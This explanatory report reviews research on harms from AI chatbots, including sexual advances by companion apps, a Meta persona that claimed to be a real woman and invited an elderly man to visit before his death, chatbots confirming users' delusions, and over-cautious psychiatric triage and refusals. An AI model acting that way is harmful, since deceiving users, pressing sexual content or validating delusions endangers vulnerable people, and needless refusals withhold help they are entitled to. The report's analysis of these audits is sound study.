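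Asking users for their age does little to stop a child who wants to use a service. Nearly half of the minors in Thorn's survey said they had used a platform, website or app before reaching its minimum age. ParentsTogether Action found that as of August 2025 a child could open an adult account on Character.AI by giving a false birth date. Doing so would also have removed the stricter filters and narrower choice of characters meant for minors.

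App stores did not reliably check users' ages either. During the period eSafety examined, Apple's age checks applied only when parents had turned on parental controls. In February 2026, Apple announced stricter checks for adult-rated apps in Australia. These checks depend on apps being rated correctly, and they may not help if a child uses a service through a web browser.

A model that estimates age can catch some children who lie about it, but it will also make mistakes. Suppose a service has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and its model identifies 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The service would leave 10,000 minors in the adult version and ask 45,000 adults to prove their age. It could catch more minors by flagging users on weaker evidence, but that would inconvenience more adults, some of whom might leave. The service therefore has a commercial reason to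 tolerate missing some minors.

Even a perfect check of the account holder's age would miss a child using a parent's tablet or an older brother's account. Aura's records include one-year-olds, which suggests that shared devices make it hard to work out a user's age.

Children who lose access to one service can also move to another. The users in the Aura study had 88 chatbot apps between them, and sexual role-play was most common on companion and role-play apps, though it also occurred on ChatGPT. Having chatbots refuse sexual role-play with all users would avoid some of this difficulty, because it doesn't depend on knowing their ages, but companies that sell such role-play to adults are unlikely to accept that. The alternative is a separate version for teenagers, such as ChatGPT for Teens, which refused sexual role-play in the Youth AI Safety Institute's 2026 test. However, a teenager who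 registers as an adult may never see that version.

It is too early to tell whether the changes have reduced children's exposure. The survey on romantic use, the Aura data and the tests of Character.AI and Meta all predate Character.AI's ban. Common Sense Media's census came four months after the ban, but it asked whether children had *ever* seen unsuitable content, so a child who saw some in 2024 would still have said yes. An annual survey asking whether children had seen sexual content in the past month would show whether exposure was falling.

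## What sexual and romantic harms do adults report?

Adults report four main harms from sexual or romantic chatbots: unwanted advances, being led to believe that a chatbot is a person, distress when a companion changes or disappears, and exposure of intimate data. Most of the evidence comes from complaints, tests of apps and individual cases, so it shows what goes wrong but not how often. In app store reviews of Replika, for example, researchers found 800 complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot.

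### Role-play that adults choose

Many adults seek out sexual or romantic role-play and value it. *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) cites an analysis of posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. About 25% of the posts described a net benefit and 3% described harm. The 3% figure is probably too low for users in general, because people who are happy with their companions are more likely to join such a community, and those who quit after a bad experience have little reason to post there.

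Whether a sexual exchange with a chatbot harmed an adult depends on whether they wanted it and how it affected them, which a chat log may not show. The user's settings aren't a reliable guide either. Replika let people choose whether their companion was a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner, but some who had paid for the romantic setting still complained that the chatbot was far more sexual than they wanted. A company that counted every sexual message its chatbot sent to adults might therefore still not know how many were harmful.

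### Unwanted advances

For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from Google's US app store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews, then used software that detects tone to select the negative ones, which left 35,105.

The researchers defined online sexual harassment as unwanted sexual behaviour on a digital platform that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. Two people applied this definition to 500 reviews and agreed almost perfectly. The language model GPT-3.5 then flagged 1,040 of all 35,105 reviews. The researchers read the flagged reviews, rejected 240 as false alarms, and grouped the other 800 by what the user complained about. Some reviews fell into more than one group.

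| Complaint | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent sexual behaviour, often after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual pictures, or requests for the user's photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Flirting or sexual content used to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Settings, downvotes or commands to stop that did not work | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances very early in the acquaintance | 79 | 9.9% |
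| Role-play that made the user uncomfortable | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

Some of these advances seem to have been sales prompts. Several users described receiving a blurred sexual picture, then an offer to unblur it if they bought a premium subscription. One received such an offer at the seventh message. Others had come to Replika for help with anxiety or to talk through a problem, and gave up when the conversation kept turning sexual. In 21 of the reviews, the writers said they were minors, and the ages of most of the other reviewers are unknown.

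The 800 complaints make up 2.3% of the negative reviews and 0.5% of all the reviews collected, and their number equals 0.008% of the 10 million registered users Replika had by October 2024. None of these percentages shows how often users are harassed, because most users never write a review and angry users are more likely to write one. Namvarpour and colleagues warn that their data may over-represent bad experiences.

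The sorting could also have missed many complaints. Outside their trial of 500 reviews, the researchers checked only the reviews that GPT-3.5 flagged. If 1% of the 34,065 unflagged reviews were complaints of harassment, the study missed about 340. The tone filter might also have discarded reviews that praised Replika warmly but mentioned that it would not stop flirting.

The reviews are more useful for showing when complaints rose and fell. Complaints peaked at 2.97% of one month's reviews. The paper gives the month as December 2023, which must be an error for December 2022, because the data end in October 2023 and the paper's own timeline puts the peak in December 2022. Replika began letting its avatars send selfies in September 2022, including erotic ones from female avatars, and added erotic selfies from male avatars that December. Complaints fell sharply after the company restricted sexual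 features in early 2023. The peak came just before the press took up the story, so news coverage can't have caused it. The new features are a more likely explanation, although they may also have attracted different users.

Brigham and colleagues studied a much wider range of products. In October 2025 they searched Apple's and Google's app stores for AI companions, girlfriends and boyfriends, and identified 489 apps. That December, one researcher tried 30 of them: the ten with the most reviews, ten picked at random from the rest of the most-reviewed tenth, and ten at random from the remainder. The researcher sent each companion the same nine messages, including one asking for something sexy, and never paid for anything.

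Only one app, Chai, sent a sexually explicit message. On an iPhone, it did so in reply to "Hi", from a companion the researcher had not set up to be sexual. On an Android phone, it did so only after the researcher asked for something sexy. Two other apps displayed nude companions without any request or payment. Three of the 30 apps therefore showed unrequested explicit material, but this share can't be generalised to all 489 apps because the sample deliberately favoured popular ones. Nine messages are also too few to detect advances that begin on the second day, such as those one Replika user described. Five of the 30 apps sold explicitly sexual chat, so a paying user might have had a different experience.

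### Chatbots that pass for people

Some Replika reviewers came to believe they were talking to a human after the chatbot told them it was a real person or was watching them through their phone's camera. Namvarpour and colleagues think the camera messages were probably hallucinations, false statements that language models produce because they sound plausible in context, but users had no easy way to know this. One was convinced that the company's staff had watched an intimate moment, and another reported panic attacks and sleepless nights after the chatbot said it would chase them.

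Companion apps do little to correct such beliefs. Brigham and colleagues found a visible notice that the content came from AI in 14 of the 30 apps. In most of those, the notice was at the top of the chat and scrolled out of sight as the chat grew longer. Only two apps kept it in view.

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, died after setting out to meet a chatbot. Dupré's *Man Falls in Love With an AI Chatbot, Dies After It Asks* reports that he had had cognitive difficulties since a stroke at 68. He exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta had adapted from an earlier one made with Kendall Jenner. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reports that the chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address.

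In March 2025 he packed a suitcase and left in the dark to catch a train to New York. His daughter had pleaded with him to stay at home, according to International Business Times UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?*. He fell in a car park near the station, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on the circumstances, but said the persona was not Kendall Jenner and did not purport to be. His daughter told Reuters she could understand a chatbot trying to hold a user's attention, perhaps to sell something. But she called it "insane" for a bot to invite someone to visit, as quoted in The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*.

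Wongbandue would have been safer with a chatbot that never claimed to be human or proposed a meeting, and the company would not have needed to know anything about his health to set those limits. An age check would not have protected him, because he was an adult. A rule against explicit content would not have been enough, because the danger came from the chatbot's claim to be real and its invitation to visit.

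This one case can't show how often chatbots mislead people with dementia, an intellectual disability or a serious mental illness. These groups are also hard to survey, because someone who believes a chatbot is a person would answer "no" when asked whether they had a relationship with one. A relative could answer instead, but may not know about the conversations. Wongbandue's daughter, for example, discovered his only later. Surveys show that people with mental health conditions turn to chatbots for support more often than others do, but they don't measure how many are harmed.

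### When a companion changes or disappears

A company can change every user's companion overnight. In early 2023, for example, Replika restricted erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority banned it from using Italians' personal data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. Some users who had regarded their chatbot as a partner reacted with grief and anger.

In the 2024 study *Deletion, departure, death*, Jaime Banks examined how people experience the loss of an AI companion. Brigham and colleagues summarise the finding as complex emotional harm and grief. Such studies can show that the grief is real, but they can't easily show what share of users would feel it, because people who weren't upset and moved to another app have little reason to take part in a study about loss.

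The addition of sexual features also upset people. In 20 of the 800 Replika complaints, long-standing users wrote that earlier versions had meant more to them. One had relied on Replika as a listener "when I had no one else" and found it painful to see the app become so sexual. The 2023 restriction reduced complaints of harassment but distressed other users by removing sexual features they valued.

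A single update can reach many attached users at once. OpenAI estimated that roughly 1.2 million people a week showed signs of emotional reliance on ChatGPT. An update could have changed the chatbot for all of them in the same week, though most might not have minded or even noticed. A company could estimate the share of users harmed by surveying a random sample before and after a change.

### Intimate data and images

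People tell companion chatbots things they might not tell anyone else. Of the 27 apps whose privacy policies Brigham and colleagues could read, 19 disclosed collecting users' conversations and 19 disclosed collecting images. Nine disclosed using such material to train AI models, and another 14 used vague phrases such as "improving our services", which could include training. Only Grok, xAI's chatbot, let people opt out of training and keep using the product.

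Seven of the 30 apps asked new users about their sexual or romantic interests. Of the apps that asked about interests or sexual orientation, only one declared in Apple's store that it collected "sensitive info", Apple's category for such data. According to their listings in Google's store, three apps did not encrypt data on its way to the company and four did not let users request its deletion. Eleven of the policies warned users not to put personal information in their chats, either at all or unless they agreed to its use.

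These findings describe what a leak could expose, not how many people have had their data leaked. Besides hackers, staff or contractors may read conversations to moderate them. Age checks protect children but can add to the privacy risk for adults. Character.AI and another popular app, Jupi AI, offered age verification through outside services that use a photograph or face scan and an identity document. A breach could connect a person's name and face to their use of a companion app.

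Companion apps can also harm people who have never used one. Of the 30 apps Brigham and colleagues studied, 14 let a user base a companion's appearance on a photograph, such as one of a colleague or former partner. Five of these also let the user control the companion's body or clothing, or offered nude images. The researchers considered these five the most likely to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. They did not try to create such images, for ethical reasons and because of the apps' terms of service, so they could not say how well any safeguards worked.

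### Explicit modes at OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI does not offer an erotic mode. Sam Altman announced one for verified adults in October 2025, but the company delayed it twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding (Android Authority, *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans*, 2026). In September the plan still had no launch date and ChatGPT's restrictions remained (Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

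Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that large technology companies were withdrawing from AI pornography even as demand for it grew. Concern about Grok contributed to the withdrawal, as events at xAI, which develops Grok, had reportedly alarmed OpenAI's investors.

xAI had taken the opposite course. It released sexualised companions and loosened its limits on sexual material as part of an effort to attract users, despite internal warnings, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users, but led to Grok*. Common Sense Media (2026) found in a January assessment that Grok's companions took part in uncensored erotic role-play. Users could raise their "relationship level" or keep up a streak of use to unlock special clothing, and the app sent notifications inviting them to continue a sexual scene.

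Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that xAI that month blocked Grok from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, after Grok users had flooded X, Musk's social network, with sexualised pictures of real people. The block did not apply to erotic conversation. In June, two former employees said that more than half of Grok's traffic involved adult material, including role-play, according to Herald Business, citing The Information. Their figure combines chats with pictures and videos, and it is a share of traffic, not of users.

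On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection law. Virginia's attorney general argues that the companies removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users to Grok (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary, replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" misused the image tool. The lawsuits centre on sexual images of children and of people who had not consented, so even a victory for the states might not stop Grok from offering erotic role-play to adults.

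## How often do chatbots answer people in distress unsafely?

In tests published in 2026, the share of replies that graders judged unsafe ranged from almost zero to more than 60%, depending mostly on the model and the scenario. In one test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed simulated users' delusions in fewer than 5% of replies, while three smaller models did so in 53% to 61%. Long conversations made some models' replies worse and others' better. But when researchers asked 15 chatbots how urgently people with psychiatric problems needed care, 97% of the wrong answers were too cautious.

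### How an audit works

Researchers first write scenarios, usually with clinicians, who check that the symptoms are realistic. Each scenario describes a person, their problem, and how much they reveal at each point in the conversation. A researcher or a second language model then plays that person in a conversation with the chatbot, and graders score the chatbot's replies against a rubric. The rubric in *Between Help and Harm*, for example, defines harmful, insufficient and exemplary support for each of six kinds of mental health crisis.

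Suppose a scenario is about Owen, a 29-year-old who has lost his job and hidden it from his family. He starts by asking for help with his CV. In his fourth message he mentions that he barely sleeps, and in his seventh he writes that he is putting his affairs in order and that his sister will soon have one less thing to worry about. The chatbot compliments him on being organised and offers a checklist for his paperwork.

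The rubric might require a reply to respond to the possible danger, ask Owen directly about suicide, and point him to urgent help. The reply about paperwork does none of these, although it would suit someone who was only moving house. A good reply would ask Owen whether he was thinking of ending his life, give him the number of a crisis line, and encourage him to ring his sister that evening. If the chatbot answered his other nine messages well, its failure rate would be 10% counted by reply but 100% counted by conversation, so a study's result depends on which it counts.

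Many replies are harder to mark. If the chatbot had said it was sorry Owen was struggling and given him a crisis number, but had not asked about suicide, one grader might pass the reply and another might fail it. Researchers therefore have two or more people grade the same replies, and often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far their agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

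If two graders agree on 85% of replies but would agree on 68% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, which is only moderate agreement. In large audits, a language model grades most of the replies, and researchers use kappa to compare a sample of its grades with human grades.

### The first tests

In 2025 a Stanford-led team tested whether chatbots could stand in for therapists. The chatbots expressed stigma towards people with some mental illnesses and often failed to challenge delusions.

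The same year, RAND tested how chatbots answer questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions by the risk that a direct answer could help someone harm themselves, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. RAND then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None directly answered the questions in the highest risk category, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those in the lowest. But the chatbots did not reliably distinguish the levels in between, and Gemini often declined to answer even low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics. RAND sent each question on its own, whereas someone like Owen reveals the danger gradually.

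### Replies to delusions

Several of the 2026 studies focused on psychosis, after news reports of people whose delusions had grown during long conversations with chatbots. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) wrote 79 messages that showed signs of psychosis, such as paranoia or exaggerated self-importance, and paired each with an ordinary message of similar length and style. In August 2025 they sent each of the 158 messages once to the free version of ChatGPT, once to the paid GPT-5 and once to the older paid GPT-4o. Clinicians who did not know which version had produced a reply rated it completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

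All three versions did much worse with the psychotic messages. For the free version, *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026) reported a 26-fold difference, while *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2026) reported a 43-fold one. Both figures are odds ratios from the study, which analysed the ratings in two ways. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 10% of ordinary messages got a poor reply (an invented figure), the odds would be 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 26 would then mean that about 74% of psychotic messages got one, which is about seven times as often rather than 26. For the paid GPT-5, whose odds ratio was about 9, the share would be about 50%.

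Shen and colleagues found no clear difference between the paid GPT-5 and GPT-4o, even though OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as safer. The free version did poorly, and far more people use it. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that ChatGPT had 900 million users but only 50 million subscribers.

SIM-VAIL, a broader audit that Weilnhammer and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, simulated users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment. The researchers combined each condition with six aims, such as getting the chatbot to agree with the user or to endorse something risky. They held 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. Concerning replies were widespread but much less so in newer models, according to the University of Oxford. They were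 most common with psychosis and mania and least common with OCD, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. A chatbot's overall score therefore depends on which conditions the testers include, and the researchers argue that no single score can capture its safety.

People with delusions are often distressed too, so a poor result could be due to the delusion or the distress. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They based 30 fictional users on 40 documented cases and had a language model play each user both with a delusion and with similar distress but no delusion. The conversations lasted 16 turns, and in the last four the user expressed thoughts of self-harm, suicide or harming someone else.

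GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed a delusion in fewer than 5% of replies, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B. The last four are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the conversations without delusions, every model's rate was below 6%. People who use only ChatGPT or Claude won't encounter these open models, but other companies can build apps on them.

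Delusions also made some models less likely to direct users to help. OLMo did this at least once in the last four turns of 66% of the conversations without a delusion, but only 22% of those with one. When Aquilina and colleagues instructed the models to assess the user's distress before replying, all of them rated it as moderate in nearly every case, with or without a delusion, so a failure to identify distress was not the cause. Instructing the open models to check for delusions, and giving them guidance on how to respond, made them less likely to confirm the delusions. But this depends on the model detecting the delusion, and OLMo missed 80% of the messages that contained one.

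*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead of simulated ones. Eighteen people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots shared their chat logs, and the researchers chose 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages. They cut each excerpt off after one of the user's messages and had other models write the next reply. A language model then checked the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour, including endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic feelings and discouraging self-harm.

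GPT-5.4 showed behaviour that could feed delusions in 15.6% of replies, a large improvement on GPT-4o, which showed it in 50.3% when the researchers ran it again on the same excerpts. The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had shown it in 86.2%, but that figure exaggerates the improvement because the researchers had picked the excerpts for their harmful replies. Progress was less even elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.7 showed behaviour that suggested a personal bond with the user in 27.0% of replies, twice the rate of the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5.

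A model can also do well on one measure and badly on another. Qwen3.5-9B fed delusions in only about 13% of replies, but when users spoke of harming themselves or others, it discouraged them just 5.0% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 63.2% of the time, and the true rate may be somewhat higher. Moore and colleagues set the grading model to report a behaviour only when the match was strong, so it missed some replies that discouraged harm, as well as some harmful ones.

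### Do long conversations make replies worse?

Most audits last 20 turns or fewer, but people who report serious harm have often used a chatbot for much longer. Among the 64 accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* that gave a duration, the median was 12 months of use. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that a short test can also miss a slow decline, because each reply may look benign while the conversation as a whole shows that the user is becoming ill.

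Replies may get worse as a conversation goes on because earlier replies that accepted a delusion act as examples for later ones. Moore and colleagues tested this by placing up to 350 earlier messages from the same conversation before an excerpt. The share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Even after the researchers accounted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, every 100 extra messages raised the rate of behaviour that feeds delusions by about four percentage points.

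Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) found in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that a longer conversation history can also make replies safer. One researcher played Lee, a fictional man with depression who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5. The team then sent five other models test messages from Lee about topics such as stopping his psychiatric medication or hiding his beliefs from his psychiatrist. Each model received the messages with no history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116. Human graders scored the replies from 0 to 3 for both risk and safety.

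GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with the full history, and Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast was already risky with no history, scoring 1.65. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became safer. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 with no history to 2.71 with 50 turns. Without history, GPT-5.2 treated some of Lee's delusional statements as philosophy or metaphor. With the earlier messages, which made it clear that he was unwell, it refused to help him test the simulation and urged him to see a professional.

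Claude's safety score also rose, from 1.96 to 2.79, but fell to 2.47 with the full history. A few of its replies accepted parts of the delusion while arguing against acting on it. Some history may help a careful model identify danger, while a much longer history may make it less cautious. This would fit the *DelusionEval* result, in which GPT-5.4 already had up to 20 messages of history and did worse as the researchers added more. The evidence is thin, however, because Nicholls and colleagues used a single invented conversation and recorded one reply to each test message.

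A chatbot's early mistakes seem to cause some of its later ones. The University of Oxford reports that when the SIM-VAIL researchers replaced a single concerning reply near the start of a conversation, later replies were safer. *Lost in Delusion* found a similar pattern in conversations about delusions, where models that had accepted the user's premises for several turns in a row were less likely to direct the user to help. Sympathy for the user's feelings had no such special effect in those conversations.

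Recent OpenAI models ranked at or near the top in all three tests below, and Grok ranked at the bottom in both tests that included it.

| Test | What it measured | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquilina and colleagues | Replies that confirmed a delusion | GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5: under 5% | Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B: 53–61% |
| Moore and colleagues | Replies that could feed delusions | GPT-5.4-mini: 11.2% | Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning version): 70.0% |
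| Nicholls and colleagues | Average risk score, from 0 to 3 | GPT-5.2 Instant: 0.12 | Grok 4.1 Fast: 1.91 |

### Medical emergencies

People also ask chatbots whether physical symptoms need urgent care. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a tool for health questions. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent test of its safety. Doctors wrote 60 cases from 21 specialties and agreed on how urgent each one was. The researchers tested each case in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or lack of insurance, collecting 960 replies in total.

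ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. The tool did well with textbook emergencies such as strokes. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but advised the patient to wait.

The 52% comes from only four of the 60 cases, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Two were about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. These were the only cases for which the doctors accepted no answer except immediate emergency care. Each case had 16 versions, so there were 64 replies, and 33 of them were not urgent enough.

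The original researchers also made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to an emergency department), and forbade it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same cases to six other models in several formats, and the results for the four emergencies changed greatly.

| Format | Emergency replies judged not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt, answered with a letter | 17% |
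| Case rewritten in a patient's words, answered with a letter | 21% |
| Case rewritten in a patient's words, answered freely | 50% |

All the free answers that failed had told the patient to get care the same day. The four-letter scale had no option for same-day care, so graders marked these answers as C, care within 24 to 48 hours. This made the models seem much more dangerous when they answered freely. The format can also make models look more dangerous when they have to choose a letter. In a separate test with another asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a letter that understated the urgency 25 times out of 25, but recommended emergency care every time it could answer in its own words.

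The test is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT Health could miss certain presentations of asthma and diabetes, but not that it misses half of all emergencies. Single-message tests also can't measure whether a chatbot would follow up sensibly. About 60% of the free answers gave advice that depended on something the patient was asked to check or report, as a doctor would do on the telephone.

Mount Sinai's researchers also found a fault in ChatGPT Health's suicide alerts, which were supposed to direct people at high risk to a crisis line. The alerts appeared less reliably when users described a specific plan to harm themselves, which is usually a sign of greater danger, than in lower-risk scenarios. Only three pairs of the 60 cases were about mental health, so the test needs repeating with more scenarios.

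### Too much caution

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave 15 chatbots 112 fictional psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment. They counted both missed emergencies and excessive caution. A test that counted only missed emergencies would give a perfect score to a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital.

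The chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%. In all 23, they still recommended care within 24 to 48 hours, often because the user was not actively suicidal or violent, even when the chatbot had noted a severe decline. In the other 763 errors, the chatbots overstated the urgency, which they did in about 61% of the cases that were not emergencies.

At these rates, if 1,000 people asked for advice and ten of them had an emergency, about 600 people would get advice that was too urgent. The chatbots would miss roughly one emergency for every 1,800 people who asked. Many of the 600 errors would be minor, such as advice to see a doctor within a week instead of at the next routine appointment. Others could send people to a crowded emergency department unnecessarily. Some errors are also a matter of opinion, because clinicians who rated the same cases agreed with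 one another only 63.1% of the time.

In ordinary conversation, an overly cautious chatbot can refuse to discuss a subject, as Gemini did when RAND asked it for basic statistics on suicide, or reply to any mention of sadness with a crisis number. In *DelusionEval*, 5.4% of all replies were refusals, compared with 13.6% in excerpts that tested how models responded to feelings about self-harm. Some of those refusals were probably right, but a classifier that only counts refusals doesn't identify which.

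Some replies are safe but cold. Aquilina and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dismissive of users' emotions than GPT-5.5 (0.71 versus 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2, where higher is more dismissive), although their graders often disagreed about which replies were dismissive. The harm from such replies is hard to measure because users who give up on the conversation leave no further messages to grade.

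### Why test results differ from everyday use

Most of these tests, including those by OpenAI and campaign groups, deliberately used difficult conversations. The SIM-VAIL researchers warn that their results do not estimate how often concerning replies occur in ordinary use. The excerpts in *DelusionEval* came from 18 people, all of whom had come to harm. Error rates for the average user are almost certainly lower.

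Even a low rate of unsafe replies can add up for someone in a long crisis. If 5% of replies were unsafe and each reply were independent, a person who received 20 of them would have a 64% chance of at least one unsafe reply (1 − 0.95²⁰). The real figure would probably be lower, because unsafe replies tend to cluster in the same conversations.

Simulated users may also be easier to help than real ones. In the psychiatric triage test, a language model wrote the users' messages, which had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed to judge the urgency. A frightened person might type two lines and leave out the most important fact. Simulated messages can also be unclear. Two raters with clinical training checked those in *Lost in Delusion*. Their ratings matched the intended level of distress well (kappa 0.81), but matched less well on whether a message contained a delusion (0.57).

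Real chat logs avoid this problem, but a safer reply cannot change what the user wrote next. In *DelusionEval*, a model that would have calmed the person down at the start still had to respond to later messages that followed from the original chatbot's encouragement.

Grading models also make errors. The one in *DelusionEval* matched human judgements 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57, so small differences between the chatbots tested may mean little. Aquilina and colleagues reported better agreement on safety, and their conclusions held when they used other grading models.

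Most researchers also test models through an API instead of the consumer app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) is unusual in comparing the two directly, and notes that researchers almost never test the apps. Moore and colleagues think that features missing from their test, such as memory and hidden instructions, may partly explain why GPT-4o did better there than in the original conversations. If so, their results could underestimate how often some products feed delusions.

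Companies also replace models faster than researchers can publish. Shen and colleagues tested ChatGPT in August 2025, and by the time their paper appeared the following March, OpenAI had released at least two newer versions. It retired GPT-4o in 2026. In August 2026, Weilnhammer and colleagues tried to repeat a few trials that had failed during their psychiatric triage test in March, but they could not complete six because Grok-3 and Grok-4 were no longer available through the service they had used.

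## Do the protections on teenage accounts work?

ChatGPT's protections for teenagers work well against sexual role-play but much less well in a crisis. In 2026 tests, it refused every request for sexual role-play from teenage accounts. But when messages called for a hotline or medical help, about a quarter of its replies mentioned neither. When testers discussed suicide on accounts linked to a parent's account, this usually triggered no alert. Most of this evidence comes from campaign groups, and OpenAI disputes some of it.

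### What OpenAI promised

In September 2025, OpenAI began letting parents link their ChatGPT accounts to their children's. According to Jackson (2025), in *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm*, software flags signs of possible harm in a child's conversations for trained staff to review. If the staff see signs of serious self-harm, OpenAI may notify the parents. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains that parents cannot read the conversations by default and that an alert contains only what they need to protect the child. The company aims to send alerts within an hour.

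ChatGPT for Teens followed on August 18, 2026. It is a set of protections that ChatGPT applies automatically when users say they are 13 to 17 or when OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised to reduce teenagers' exposure to harmful material on topics such as self-harm, eating disorders and sex, and to extend the parental alerts to eating disorders. It also said that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, and that reminders would encourage teenagers to take breaks.

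Parents who have not linked their account to their teenager's get no alerts, though the content limits still apply. Teenagers can also unlink the accounts at any time, so those who want to hide a problem from their parents can stop the alerts.

### Crisis conversations

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT before the launch, from July 13 to August 17, and after it, from August 25 to September 28. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, mostly from accounts with stated ages of 13 to 17, and generally kept the default settings.

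The content limits mostly worked. ChatGPT refused all the romantic and sexual role-play prompts in both periods. It generally did not provide methods of self-harm, plans for restricting food, or advice on hiding self-harm. But the filter missed some less obvious cases. When a tester asked ChatGPT whether it was cheating on them, it answered as though it were the tester's partner. It also said it would not role-play a scene in which someone threatened to harm herself, then began the scene in the next sentence.

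ChatGPT did worse at directing teenagers to help. The table covers the 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to call for a crisis resource.

| What the reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
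| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute counted a reply as a miss if it included none of the first three, and 26% of ChatGPT's replies after the launch were misses. Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult did not count, but 94% of the replies included it, so at most 6% offered neither that nor any of the first three. For a teenager who can trust a parent, the replies were much better than the 26% miss rate suggests. Encouragement to talk to an adult is less useful to someone like the 14-year-old in one of the institute's scenarios, who lives with an abusive father.

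The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts, which could easily be chance. Mentions of hotlines fell more overall, but the change varied by topic. After the launch, ChatGPT named a hotline in 3% of its replies about depression, down from 63%, and in 77% of its replies about suicide and self-harm, down from 88%. For substance use, the rate rose from 4% to 58%. OpenAI may have altered the underlying model over the same period, so the new protections may not have caused these changes.

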